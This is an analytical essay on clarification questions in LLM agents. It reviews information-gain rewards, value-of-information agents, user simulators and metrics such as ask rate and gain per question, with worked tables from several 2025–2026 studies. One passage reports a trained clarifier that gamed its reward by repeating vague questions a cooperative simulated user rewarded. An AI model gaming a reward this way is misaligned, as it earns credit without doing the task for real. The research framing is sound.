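Grading one question by running the task to the end many times takes a lot of compute. It takes less to check whether the answer made a model more confident in the user's true goal, which the tester knows. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses this measure as a training reward.

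They worked with tau-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A second, smaller model, the clarifier, reads the conversation after each of the agent's tool calls and either does nothing or asks the user one question. Its reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(g_j \mid x, Q, A, g_{<j}) \;-\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(g_j \mid x, g_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. The true goal is written as a text of $L$ tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and $g_j$ is the $j$-th token. The tester records the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. The reward is the average log probability when the model sees the question and answer, minus the average when it doesn't. A clarifier that doesn't ask gets a reward of 0.

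In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange slightly lowered the average log probability of the tokens in the true goal, from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how the customer wanted to pay revealed the gift card number and raised the average to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. In ordinary probabilities, a typical token went from about 3.8% to 7.3%.

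This reward is calculated after the fact, from the answer the user actually gave. Before the division by $L$, it equals the logarithm of how many times as likely the answer is from a user with the true goal as from users in general. In the folder example with a reliable reply, the reward would be log(1/0.2), or 1.61, for "archive" and log(1/0.8), or 0.22, for "delete". The same question therefore gets about seven times as much reward when the user wants the less likely option. The average, weighted by 20% and 80%, is 0.50 nats, which equals the information gain of 0.72 bits calculated earlier.

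Like any measure of information gain, the reward doesn't account for how much the user could lose. Suppose the goal is 60 tokens long and the only uncertain token is either "archive" or "delete". Asking which one the user meant decides whether they lose 300 minutes, but the question would earn at most 1.61/60, or about 0.03. That is less than a twentieth of the reward for asking for the gift card number. Questions about long details in short goals earn the most, regardless of the potential loss.

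Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 500 shop conversations and tested it on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the agent. "Average" is the mean of the two domains.

| Clarifier | Questions per task | Shop success (%) | Airline success (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 16.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 |
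| Trained on a judge's ratings of its questions | 2.9 | 18.3 | 8.0 | 13.2 |
| Trained on the reward above | 1.3 | 18.3 | 17.3 | 17.8 |

The trained clarifier gained 2.4 points over asking no questions, while the untrained one asked more than three times as many questions and gained nothing.

The gain is small for the size of the test, at about two more shop tasks and one or two more airline tasks solved. Deng and colleagues averaged three runs of each task, and the gain is smaller than its standard error, which is roughly 2.6 points if those runs are fully independent and 4.4 if repeating a task adds no information. At these success rates, a tester would need about 3,800 independent runs each with and without the clarifier to detect a gain of 2.4 points reliably. The clarifier was also very small by current standards, at 1.7 billion parameters, and the agent failed most tasks with or without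 it.

A test with five agents gives better support. The same trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. Success rose for every agent in both domains, which is unlikely to be chance, although all ten results come from the same clarifier and the same 165 tasks. The sizes of the individual rises, from 0.9 to 12 points, are much less certain.

Deng and colleagues also tested how much full information would help. When the simulated user stated the whole goal at the start, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 18.0% of tasks, only 2.6 points more than with no clarifier. Missing information was therefore a minor cause of failure for an agent this weak. On the airline tasks, the agent did slightly better with the clarifier than with the full statement (17.3% against 16%). Deng and colleagues suggest that receiving the details gradually is easier for the agent,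 but the gap is less than one task out of 50 and could just as well be due to chance.

In one of the failures they examined, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, and it was unclear whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the whole trip. The clarifier asked only after the agent had bought the upgrade. This shows another weakness of the reward, which an informative answer earns even when it comes too late to guide the action. Since this clarifier speaks only after a tool call, it could ask about the folder only after the agent had deleted it.

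*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* uses a similar reward, but Li and colleagues measure the probabilities with a separate model that never changes. Deng and colleagues use the model they are training, so their measure shifts as the model learns. Li and colleagues also include the question in both calculations and remove only the reply, so the question's wording adds nothing to the reward by itself. Because a reward for good questions gives no signal in runs where the model never asks, they add a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an unclear request and a penalty of 0.3 for asking about a clear one or not asking about an unclear one. When they left this part out, the model asked about far fewer of the unclear requests. The model needed labelled examples to learn when to ask, in addition to the reward that taught it how.

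### How the simulated user changes the result

All these measurements depend on who answers. Suppose an agent asks "Is this an important project?" about the folder. If the simulated user says yes and adds that the folder should go to the archive, the answer removes all the uncertainty, and an irrelevant question looks as valuable as the right one.

Deng and colleagues ran into this during training. The standard tau-Bench user is cooperative and tended to reveal the next part of the goal when asked a vague question, such as whether there was anything else to add. The clarifier quickly learned to repeat such questions, which earned high rewards. For training, they therefore wrote a strict user simulator that answers vague questions with a phrase like "No, that's all" and gives details only when the question is specific. The success rates in the table come from the standard user, so it is unknown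 how much the trained clarifier would gain with a strict one.

Other tests also use strict simulators, as Pu and colleagues do. In *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, the simulator releases a prepared answer only when the agent asks about its topic. The simulator in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) dismisses any question that its hidden statement of the user's meaning doesn't cover. Such rules deny credit to vague questions, but also to good questions whose answers the test's author never wrote down.

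A simulator may not strictly follow its written instructions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses a simulator that is told to give one detail at a time. In an audit of 667 of its answers to each of two trained assistants, 31% of the answers to one assistant and 20% of those to the other contained two or more hidden details. The details were nearly always on the topic of the question, but a single broad question could still collect several. Another language model did the auditing, so the percentages are estimates.

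*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing the customer in the same 165 tau-Bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more details at the start and were politer and more patient. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

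In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on the full set from 67.0% to 75.9%, a larger shift than the gain from Deng and colleagues' clarifier. The researchers also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 of the tasks with the agent. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded in 39% of runs with Americans. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded in 30.8% of runs with them. Part of this second gap is a selection effect, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row.

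If a simulator raises every score by the same amount, the increase cancels out in a comparison of runs with and without questions. The differences between simulators and people are unlikely to cancel out, and they bias the measured value of questions in opposite directions. A simulator that states most of the details in its first message leaves the agent less to ask about, which makes questions look less valuable than they would be with people. But simulators also answer more accurately, which makes questions look more valuable. Of 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user alone for 62% and 40%, respectively.

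The people in both studies played their parts from written instructions. Overlooking a line on an instruction sheet is easier than forgetting what one wants to buy, so these studies may exaggerate how often real users give wrong answers. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so an estimate of a question's worth from one group may not apply to another.

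The checker is another source of error. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had done the task. The participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that tau-Bench's checker had marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the runs the checker had passed. A question that led to a result the user was happy with could therefore get no credit from the checker.

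Better prompting may not fix the simulators. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. Neither study ran its agent both with and without the ability to ask, so neither measured how much asking helps with real people. Adding that comparison to the smaller set would measure it directly.

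## Do agents that calculate the value of questions perform better?

An agent can estimate a question's value before asking it and use the estimate to decide whether to ask and what to ask. Agents that do this have usually outscored agents that follow simpler rules, but the margins are small, and the simpler agents can score higher when the penalty for asking is large.

### Ranking questions on help forums

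The method entered language processing through Rao and Daumé's *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018). Their model ranks the questions a reader might ask in reply to a post on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. In their example, an Ubuntu user wants help with system settings. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the likely answer would help. Asking the make of the user's wifi card is irrelevant. Asking whether the user has one exact version is too narrow, because a "no" would reveal little.

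For each candidate question $q$, the model estimates how likely each answer $a$ is and how much more complete the post would be with it, then averages:

$$\text{score}(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{post}, q)\; U(\text{post} + a)$$

Unlike the value formula, Rao and Daumé's model doesn't subtract the value of acting without an answer. This doesn't change the ranking, because the same amount would be subtracted for every question about a post. But the model also doesn't penalize asking, so it can rank questions but can't determine whether to ask one at all. Its measure of usefulness, $U$, doesn't measure the user's loss either. Rao and Daumé trained the model on about 62,000 posts where someone had asked a question and the post's author had replied. For each post, they labelled the original question and answer as useful, and nine other pairs from similar posts as not useful.

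Ten experts then judged 500 posts, with two experts each picking the best of ten candidate questions for every post. The model's top choice matched an expert's pick for 27.7% of posts, compared with 25.2% for a neural network that used the same text without the formula and 17.5% for a random order. When Rao and Daumé removed the original question from the candidates, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant. The experts rarely agreed on the best question, but one expert's best question was nearly always acceptable to the other. If most posts have several good questions, ranking them more precisely can't help much.

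### Splitting the possibilities evenly

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, have a model choose questions by information gain. The model drafts a set of solutions that fit what the user has said so far and writes five candidate questions. For each question, it works out what the answer would be if each draft were the right one, then asks the question whose answers split the drafts most evenly. For example, "a function to search for an item in a list" could mean a function that returns the item's position or one that only reports whether the item is there, so a question that separates these two kinds of draft scores well.

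The method counts all the drafts as equally likely. Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried weighting them by the model's own probabilities, but this did clearly worse in an animal-guessing game, which they attribute to biases in those probabilities. Value-of-information methods need probabilities, so they could be hurt by the same biases. In the folder example, treating "delete" and "archive" as equally likely would lower the value of a perfect answer from 4 minutes to 2.5.

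The formula from Kobalczyk and colleagues subtracts a penalty from the information gain, but they held the penalty constant in the experiments, so it never affected which question the agent chose. The method also has no rule for when to stop asking. The agents asked a set number of questions, and the paper leaves open how an agent should recognise an unclear request or decide that it knows enough.

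With ten questions per game, GPT-3.5 guessed animals better when it chose questions by information gain than when it wrote a single question each turn or picked its favourite of five. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model. On 48 programming tasks, where each "question" was a test case for the user to confirm or complete, choosing test cases by information gain also led to more correct programs, and again the stronger models improved less. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may benefit even less.

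### An agent that asks or commits

Dong and colleagues added the two missing parts, a loss from acting wrongly and a rule for when to stop. Their agent repeats these steps:

1. The model states a probability for each possible meaning of the request.
2. It writes a few questions with a fixed set of replies, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts the reply under each possible meaning.
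4. It adds each imagined reply to the conversation and states its probabilities again. The agent calculates each question's net value from these figures.
5. If any question has a positive net value, the agent asks the best one and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

They tested the agent on four tasks. In the first two, it asks yes/no questions. One is to guess which of 100 animals is the right one, for a prize of 1. The other is to diagnose one of 15 illnesses, for a prize of 10, and is based on real conversations between doctors and patients. The third task is to predict which of three flights a user will prefer, given five of the user's earlier choices. The fourth is to buy a product in a simulated online shop after Dong and colleagues have removed details such as size or colour from the request. Another model scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches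 the right product.

They compared the agent with four simpler approaches: never asking, always asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when it needs to, and asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold.

### Scores over a range of prices

The shared score for the animal and diagnosis games works out as the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before charges. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores at five prices. The best simpler approach is whichever scored highest at each price.

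| Price per question | Best simpler approach | Its score | Agent that calculates value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Ask 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The agent that calculates value does better at the three lowest prices and worse at the two highest. Dong and colleagues still describe the gain as up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings" in the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, but that figure comes from the middle price in this table.

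An earlier version of the paper claims that the agent matches or beats the best tuned baselines in 18 of 20 conditions, but it doesn't list the conditions. Comparing the agent with each of the four simpler approaches at each of the five prices would give 20 comparisons, of which the agent loses two. If the conditions were counted this way, the 18 successes include wins over weak approaches. The agent beat the best of the four approaches at three of the five prices.

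The paper's appendix reports results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on all the tasks at prices of 0.01 and 0.05. Together with the other three prices from the table, that makes 15 combinations of model, task and price. The agent matched or beat the best simpler approach in 10 of them. It did best on flights, where it won all four comparisons. In the shop it tied at the lower price and fell slightly behind at the higher one, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 with the calculation and 0.54 by never asking.

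The appendix also reports different results for two of the conditions in the table. For Gemini, the agent leads by 0.26 points instead of 1.36 at a price of 0.05, and by 1.42 points instead of 0.34 at a price of 0.01. The figures probably come from separate runs. If so, a lead of about one point is no larger than the variation between runs.

Dong and colleagues picked the best of nine settings of the simpler approaches separately for each price. This favours the simpler approaches, because the best of nine results is partly luck and a real agent would have to settle on one setting in advance. If GPT-4.1 had to use one setting at both prices in the combined games, the best would be to allow 15 questions, which scores 13.90 at the lower price and 7.50 at the higher. The agent that calculates value scores 14.14 and 9.07 without any tuning. A simple approach tuned for the lower price alone does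 slightly better there, scoring 14.40 by asking 20 questions. The evidence is therefore stronger that calculating value avoids the need to tune than that it gives a higher best score.

### Overestimated questions

An agent with accurate probabilities never expects to do worse than it would by acting at once. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, Gemini scored almost a point lower on average than it would have by never asking, which suggests that it overestimated the value of its questions.

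The separate results for the two games in the appendix figures support this. The table shows Gemini's scores with a penalty of 0.05 per question, calculated from its accuracy and the number of questions it asked.

| Approach | Ten animal games | One diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Ask 5 questions | −0.90 | 2.65 | 1.75 |
| Ask until 50% confident | −0.24 | 2.44 | 2.21 |
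| Prompted to ask when needed | 0.41 | 3.38 | 3.79 |
| Calculate value | −0.60 | 4.65 | 4.05 |

In the animal game, the agent that calculated value scored worse than blind guessing would have. It asked 4.2 questions per game, which lowered its score by 0.21, and guessed right 15% of the time. Its whole advantage came from the diagnosis task, where it was right 50% of the time, compared with 37% for the best of the other approaches.

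The first question in the animal game is worth only 0.01 if all the animals are equally likely, so an agent that accurately calculated the value of one question ahead would never ask it at a penalty of 0.05. Both models asked it, so they must have overvalued their early questions. In one example in the paper, the model was 5% confident in its best guess after a single reply, yet it valued the next question at 0.26. A question with three possible replies (yes, no or maybe) can at most triple the chance of a correct guess, here from 5% to 15%, so the question was worth at most 0.10.

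The same error helped GPT-4.1. With 0.05 deducted per question, it asked 11.5 questions per animal game and guessed 74% of the animals, scoring about 0.17 per game compared with 0.01 for guessing at once. Its exaggerated estimates led it to ask early questions that help only in combination, which an accurate but short-sighted agent would have skipped. GPT-4.1's good score therefore depends partly on two errors cancelling out, and there is no reason to expect that in other tasks.

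The calculation helped more with illnesses than with animals, although the models were better calibrated on animals. The size of the reward probably explains this, because an agent that asks too many questions loses little when a correct diagnosis earns 10. The calibration check also covered only the model's top guess, whereas the calculation uses the probability of every possible meaning.

The tests are also easier than real work in ways that suit the calculation. The agent has a complete list of the possible animals or illnesses, and its questions have fixed replies. Dong and colleagues describe the questions as predefined, though their prompts for the two guessing games ask the model to write five new ones each time. Users' requests rarely come with a list of everything they might mean, and a model that writes its own list may leave out what the user meant.

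Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to each question. They call this linear penalty a first approximation and note that the calculation would work with any other penalty.

### Confidence thresholds as a rival

The strongest alternative to calculating value is a confidence threshold, where the agent asks questions until it is, say, 90% sure and then acts. This needs only one estimate of confidence before each decision, without a loss table, a list of replies or imagined conversations. An agent like Dong and colleagues', which evaluates 15 imagined replies before each question, makes about 180 extra estimates in a game with a dozen questions, and the scores don't include a penalty for them.

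A fixed confidence threshold suits only one ratio of the penalty for asking to the loss from a wrong answer, so the two methods differ when the stakes vary. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the threshold agent asked 17 questions to become 90% sure that the animal was an alpaca. The agent that calculated the value of questions made the same correct guess after eight. In a diagnosis example, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% sure of the wrong illness, while the other agent asked four more and changed its answer. These examples don't show how often calculating the value of questions makes a difference.

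An agent that uses a confidence threshold also doesn't consider whether any question can help. If two illnesses have the same symptoms and are equally likely, no question about symptoms will raise the agent's confidence above 50%. An agent with a 90% threshold would keep asking until it ran out of questions, while one that calculated their value would see that they were all worth 0 and stop.

Dong and colleagues could have tested thresholds more thoroughly, since their appendix lists only 50%, 70% and 90%. By the formula 1 − c/L, if a question carries a penalty of 0.05 and would settle the matter, an agent should act without asking only when it is 95% sure of an animal or 99.5% sure of a diagnosis. The right threshold is lower when each question settles only part of the matter, but 90% was the best of the three for GPT-4.1 at both penalties in the combined games, and a higher one might have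 done better still. Separate thresholds for animals and illnesses would make the test even stronger, since people who deploy agents can often tell a high-stakes task from a trivial one.

### SAGE-Agent

Each of an agent's tools has a definition that specifies the details, called parameters, that it needs. A calendar tool, for example, may need a date, a time and a list of guests. *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses these definitions to list what a request could mean. Its SAGE-Agent drafts possible tool calls and marks the parameters that the user hasn't settled. In the paper's example, a user with two contacts named Alex asks to call "Alex from work". Only one has a work number, so the agent can make the call without asking.

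If a parameter has a fixed set of possible values, SAGE-Agent treats them as equally likely. It multiplies the probabilities of a call's parameters to get the probability of the whole call. The value of a question is the increase in the probability that the best call is right:

$$\text{value}(q) = \sum_{m} \max_{c \in C_m} \pi(c) \;-\; \max_{c} \pi(c)$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the probability of call $c$, and $C_m$ is the group of calls that fit the $m$-th possible answer. The agent subtracts a penalty of 0.5 for each earlier question about the same parameter. It stops asking when the probability of the best call is high enough, when the best remaining question scores less than a tenth of that probability, or when it has used up its questions.

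Suppose a user asks an agent to put a folder on "the backup drive" and there are three. Each drive has a 1/3 probability of being the right one, so a question that identifies it is worth 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The first question has no penalty. If the reply is unhelpful, asking again scores 0.17, which is still high enough to ask. A third question would score −0.33, so the agent picks a drive instead.

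This formula doesn't include a loss. The agent earns 1 for the call the user wanted and 0 for any other, so a wrong stock order counts the same as a wrong command to a car. The formula also mostly ignores the user's time, because SAGE-Agent penalizes only repeated questions about the same parameter. Only the stopping rule and the maximum number of questions limit the first question about each parameter. When the possible calls are equally likely, the stopping rule doesn't limit these questions, because any question that separates two such calls is worth at least as much as the probability of the best call, ten times what the rule requires. An agent facing a tool with six unclear parameters could therefore ask six questions without any penalty.

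When one call is more likely than the rest, the rule becomes a confidence threshold. A question that settles which call is right is worth $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability of the best call. The agent asks if this is at least $0.1\pi$, which is true until $\pi$ reaches about 91%. This is equivalent to assuming that a question loses 9% as much time as a mistake, which is 27 minutes when a wrong deletion loses 300 minutes and 27 seconds when a wrong archiving loses 5 minutes. An agent that was 95% sure the user wanted the folder deleted would delete it without asking, at an expected loss of 15 minutes.

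### Results on ClarifyBench

Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, their own set of 716 samples. It covers 92 tools for editing documents, controlling vehicles, trading stocks, booking travel and managing files. Some requests are clear, some lack details and some would cause an error if the agent carried them out literally. The reported counts for these three types add up to only 652. The researchers made many of the unclear requests by hiding up to three details of a working tool call and having a model rewrite the request without them. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and adds follow-up requests.

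The table gives the results on unclear requests for two models. Coverage is the percentage of tool calls that exactly match the correct ones.

| Agent | Coverage, GPT-4o | Questions, GPT-4o | Coverage, Qwen2.5-14B | Questions, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent that can ask | 42.9 | 2.68 | 40.3 | 1.78 |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues' method | 45.6 | 3.42 | 43.0 | 2.45 |
| Prompted to look for ambiguity first | 54.3 | 2.07 | 52.5 | 1.89 |
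| Prompted with the tool definitions | 55.7 | 2.56 | 51.1 | 2.07 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7 | 1.39 | 54.6 | 1.41 |

SAGE-Agent had the highest coverage and asked the fewest questions with both models, so it ranks first however heavily questions are penalized. Kobalczyk and colleagues' method, which Suri and colleagues adapted to use less text, asked the most questions and did little better than the plain agent.

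Suri and colleagues summarise the results as 7–39% more coverage with 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (2026), the version published in July, keeps these figures. The coverage gains are relative and apply only to GPT-4o, where they amount to 4 to 17 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-14B, the method beat the best alternative by 2 points. The 2.7-fold reduction in questions comes from clear requests. On unclear ones, GPT-4o asked 1.5 to 2.5 times fewer questions.

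The evidence that these agents ask fewer questions is stronger than the evidence that they improve coverage. If the spreads that Suri and colleagues report are between tasks, GPT-4o's 4-point lead in coverage is about 1.8 standard errors, and Qwen's 2-point lead is less than one. GPT-4o's reduction in questions, compared with the rival that asked the fewest, is more than three standard errors.

The questions may also have contributed little to the extra coverage. On clear requests, where the agent has nothing to find out, SAGE-Agent still beat the best rival by 3.6 points with GPT-4o, almost as much as on unclear ones. Drafting several tool calls and checking them against the definitions may help the model fill in the details correctly. SAGE-Agent also asked 1.08 questions per clear request, about half as many as its rivals, but nearly all of its questions were presumably needless.

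Suri and colleagues varied the penalty for repeated questions on 70 samples of each type. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18% on unclear requests and by about a quarter on the others, while coverage changed by less than 3%. If the 18% cut holds for all the unclear requests, SAGE-Agent would have asked about 1.7 questions without the penalty, still fewer than any of its rivals. Most of the reduction relative to them therefore comes from how the agent chooses questions and decides to stop.

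Suri and colleagues also used the agent's certainty to set rewards in training. A correct tool call earned more when the model's certainty was high, and a correct decision to ask earned more when it was low. On When2Call, a test of whether a model should call a tool, ask, answer directly or decline, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 36.7% to 62.9%. Training with an ordinary reward raised the larger model's accuracy to only 45.1%. These results are the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. Like the agent's scoring rule, the reward does not account for how much damage a wrong call would do.

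## Do rankings by net value differ from rankings by ask rate?

Suppose a tester gives four agents the same 100 tasks. In 20 of them, the request has a dangerous ambiguity, and a wrong guess wastes 50 minutes of the user's time. In another 30, the ambiguity is trivial, and a wrong guess wastes 2 minutes. The other 50 requests are clear. When a request is ambiguous, an agent that guesses is wrong half the time, and an agent that asks always gets the right answer from the user. Agent A asks on all 100 tasks, B only on the 20 dangerous ones, C only on the 30 trivial ones, and D never asks.

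Guessing on the dangerous tasks wastes 500 minutes on average (20 × 50 × 0.5), and guessing on the trivial ones wastes 30. If a question takes *c* minutes, the total time lost, in minutes, is 100*c* for A, 20*c* + 30 for B, 30*c* + 500 for C and 530 for D.

| Agent | Ask rate | Cost at *c* = 0.2 | Cost at *c* = 3 | Cost at *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always asks | 100% | 20 | 300 | 3,000 |
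| C, asks on trivial tasks | 30% | 506 | 590 | 1,400 |
| B, asks on dangerous tasks | 20% | 34 | 90 | 630 |
| D, never asks | 0% | 530 | 530 | 530 |

From best to worst, the order is A, B, C, D when a question takes 12 seconds; B, A, D, C when it takes 3 minutes; and D, B, C, A when it takes half an hour.

C asks more often than B and does worse no matter how many minutes a question takes, because it uses more of the user's time and still guesses on every dangerous task. Ranking these four agents from most to least frequent asker is therefore always wrong. Ranking them from least to most frequent is right only if a question takes more than 25 minutes, the average loss that a question on a dangerous task prevents. At 3 minutes per question, neither ranking is correct.

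I chose these agents to be extreme, and real ones spread their questions less neatly.

### Ask rate and gain in LHAW

LHAW (Pu et al., Scale AI, February 2026) reports ask rates for five models and how much asking improved their results. The researchers started with tasks from MCP-Atlas, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Bench Pro that leading models could complete, or half complete, when given the full request. Gemini 3 Flash split each request into pieces of information and rewrote it with one or two of them deleted.

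The researchers then ran agents on each shortened request several times. They labelled a request "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if results varied and "benign" if every attempt succeeded. They discarded requests that had become different tasks.

This left 285 requests: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Running agents is a better check than having a model judge whether a request sounds unclear. But Pu and colleagues chose the proportions of the three labels, which largely determine how useful asking looks. On MCP-Atlas, the ability to ask raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved in at least one of three attempts from 14% to 70% on outcome-critical requests, from 73% to 77% on divergent ones and from 90% to 100% on benign ones. Outcome-critical requests made up half of that test and accounted for 28 of the 31 points of overall improvement.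 None of the 285 requests is complete, so an agent that always asks has few chances to waste a question.

The published number of questions per run is an average over only the runs in which the agent asked. Gain per question is the rise in the score, in points, divided by the number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, the published gains match this formula only if the divisor counts every question across all 300 runs. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about 185 questions and its average score rose by 23.3 points, which gives the published 0.13.

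The 0.13 points is the effect of one question on the average over 300 runs. A question from Sonnet 4.5 added about 38 points out of 100 to the run in which the agent asked it.

The table uses the MCP-Atlas results. The score is the average percentage of a task's checks that a run passes. Pu and colleagues don't penalize questions, so the three net columns are new calculations from their figures. Each net value is the model's gain minus the penalty per question times its questions per run, this time averaged over all 300 runs. A penalty of 5 means a question is as bad as losing 5% of a task.

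| Model | Ask rate (%) | Questions per run | Gain from asking | Published gain per question | Net gain at price 1 | Net gain at price 5 | Net gain at price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 1.61 | 22.8 | 0.05 | 21.2 | 14.7 | −9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 0.69 | 23.1 | 0.11 | 22.4 | 19.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 0.62 | 23.3 | 0.13 | 22.7 | 20.2 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 0.54 | 21.0 | 0.13 | 20.5 | 18.3 | 10.2 |
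| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 0.46 | 17.1 | 0.12 | 16.6 | 14.8 | 7.9 |

With a penalty of 1 point per question, ranking by ask rate nearly matches ranking by net value, and only GPT-5.2 is out of place. At 5 points, GPT-5.2 drops to last, just behind Gemini 3 Flash. At 20 points, it does worse than if it had never asked, while the other four models still benefit from asking. GPT-5.2 asked about one more question per run than Sonnet 4.5 and gained slightly less, so its extra questions appear to have added nothing.

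Ranked by gain per question, GPT-5.2 is again the least efficient, but Opus 4.5 is fourth. By net gain, Opus 4.5 is second at 1 and 5 points and third at 20.

The smaller differences are unreliable. The top three models' gains are within half a point of each other. Another table in the paper lists Gemini 3 Pro's gain as 25.2 instead of 21.0, which would put it first at all three prices, but the published gain per question is consistent with 21.0. The ask rates are also doubtful, since a separate count shows Sonnet 4.5 asking in 167 of 300 runs (56%), while the main table lists 73%.

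On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash scored 7 points higher in the runs where it could ask questions, even though it never asked one. Some of that difference may be chance. Agents that could ask also received a warning that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. This warning could make an agent more careful without leading it to ask.

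The count of questions also depends on how an agent groups them into messages. Pu and colleagues used a model to judge question quality, and it flagged problems in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained questions, most often because the agent had bundled several into one message. A bundle counts as one question, so an agent that sent the same questions separately would get the same information but a lower gain per question.

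### The flaw in gain per question

Suppose one agent gains 10 points from a single question and another gains 40 points from five. The first gains more per question, 10 points against 8. If each question deducts *c* points, their net gains are 10 − *c* and 40 − 5*c*, so the second agent has the higher net gain whenever *c* is below 7.5. When *c* is 5, for example, the second agent nets 15 points and the first nets 5.

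Ranking by gain per question rewards an agent for stopping after its best question. Suppose the second agent's first question was worth 20 points and the other four were worth 5 each. Dropping those four would raise its gain per question from 8 to 20, but with 1 point deducted for each question, it would lower its net gain from 35 to 19.

Gain per question, expressed per run, is the penalty for asking at which an agent would score the same whether it asked as it did or never asked. On MCP-Atlas, this break-even penalty is about 14 points for GPT-5.2 and between 33 and 39 for the other four. It shows whether an agent's questions were worthwhile as a whole, but not which agent to use.

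In a post about LHAW, Pu and colleagues conclude that the strongest agents extract the most value from each interaction, but their MCP-Atlas results don't support this. Opus 4.5 had the highest score with and without questions, and four of the five models had a lower ask rate or a higher gain per question than GPT-5.2 without matching it on every test.

On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% of runs and had the highest reported gain per question of any model on any test, 0.24. But it improved by only 4.8 points, against 7.1 for Opus 4.5 and 6.5 for GPT-5.2. The 0.24 is also hard to reproduce. It implies about 20 questions in total, while the published ask rate and questions per run imply nearly 50, which would lower the gain per question to about 0.10.

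### Why weak agents earn more credit

Gain from asking has a problem that subtracting a price doesn't fix, because it compares each agent with its own unaided performance.

Suppose two agents face a task where a wrong guess wastes 50 minutes. The weak agent guesses wrong half the time. The strong one looks through the user's files first and guesses wrong 10% of the time. The same question with the same answer is worth 25 minutes to the weak agent and 5 to the strong one. If the question takes 1 minute, both should ask, and the user loses 1 minute either way, but the net value is 24 minutes for the weak agent and 4 for the strong one.

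If the question takes 10 minutes, the weak agent should still ask, for a net value of 15. The strong agent should act on its guess, which loses 5 minutes on average, and it scores zero because it didn't ask. The user is better off with the strong agent, even though it has the lower score. A developer who trained an agent on this score could raise the score by making the agent worse at finding things out for itself.

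Scoring the whole run avoids this problem. The score is the result achieved minus the penalties for all the questions asked, so every agent is measured from the same baseline of zero, and a strong agent still gets credit for what it worked out without asking. The table shows this calculation for the MCP-Atlas figures.

| Model | Score without asking | Score with asking | Whole-run score at price 1 | At price 5 | At price 20 |
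|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.9 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
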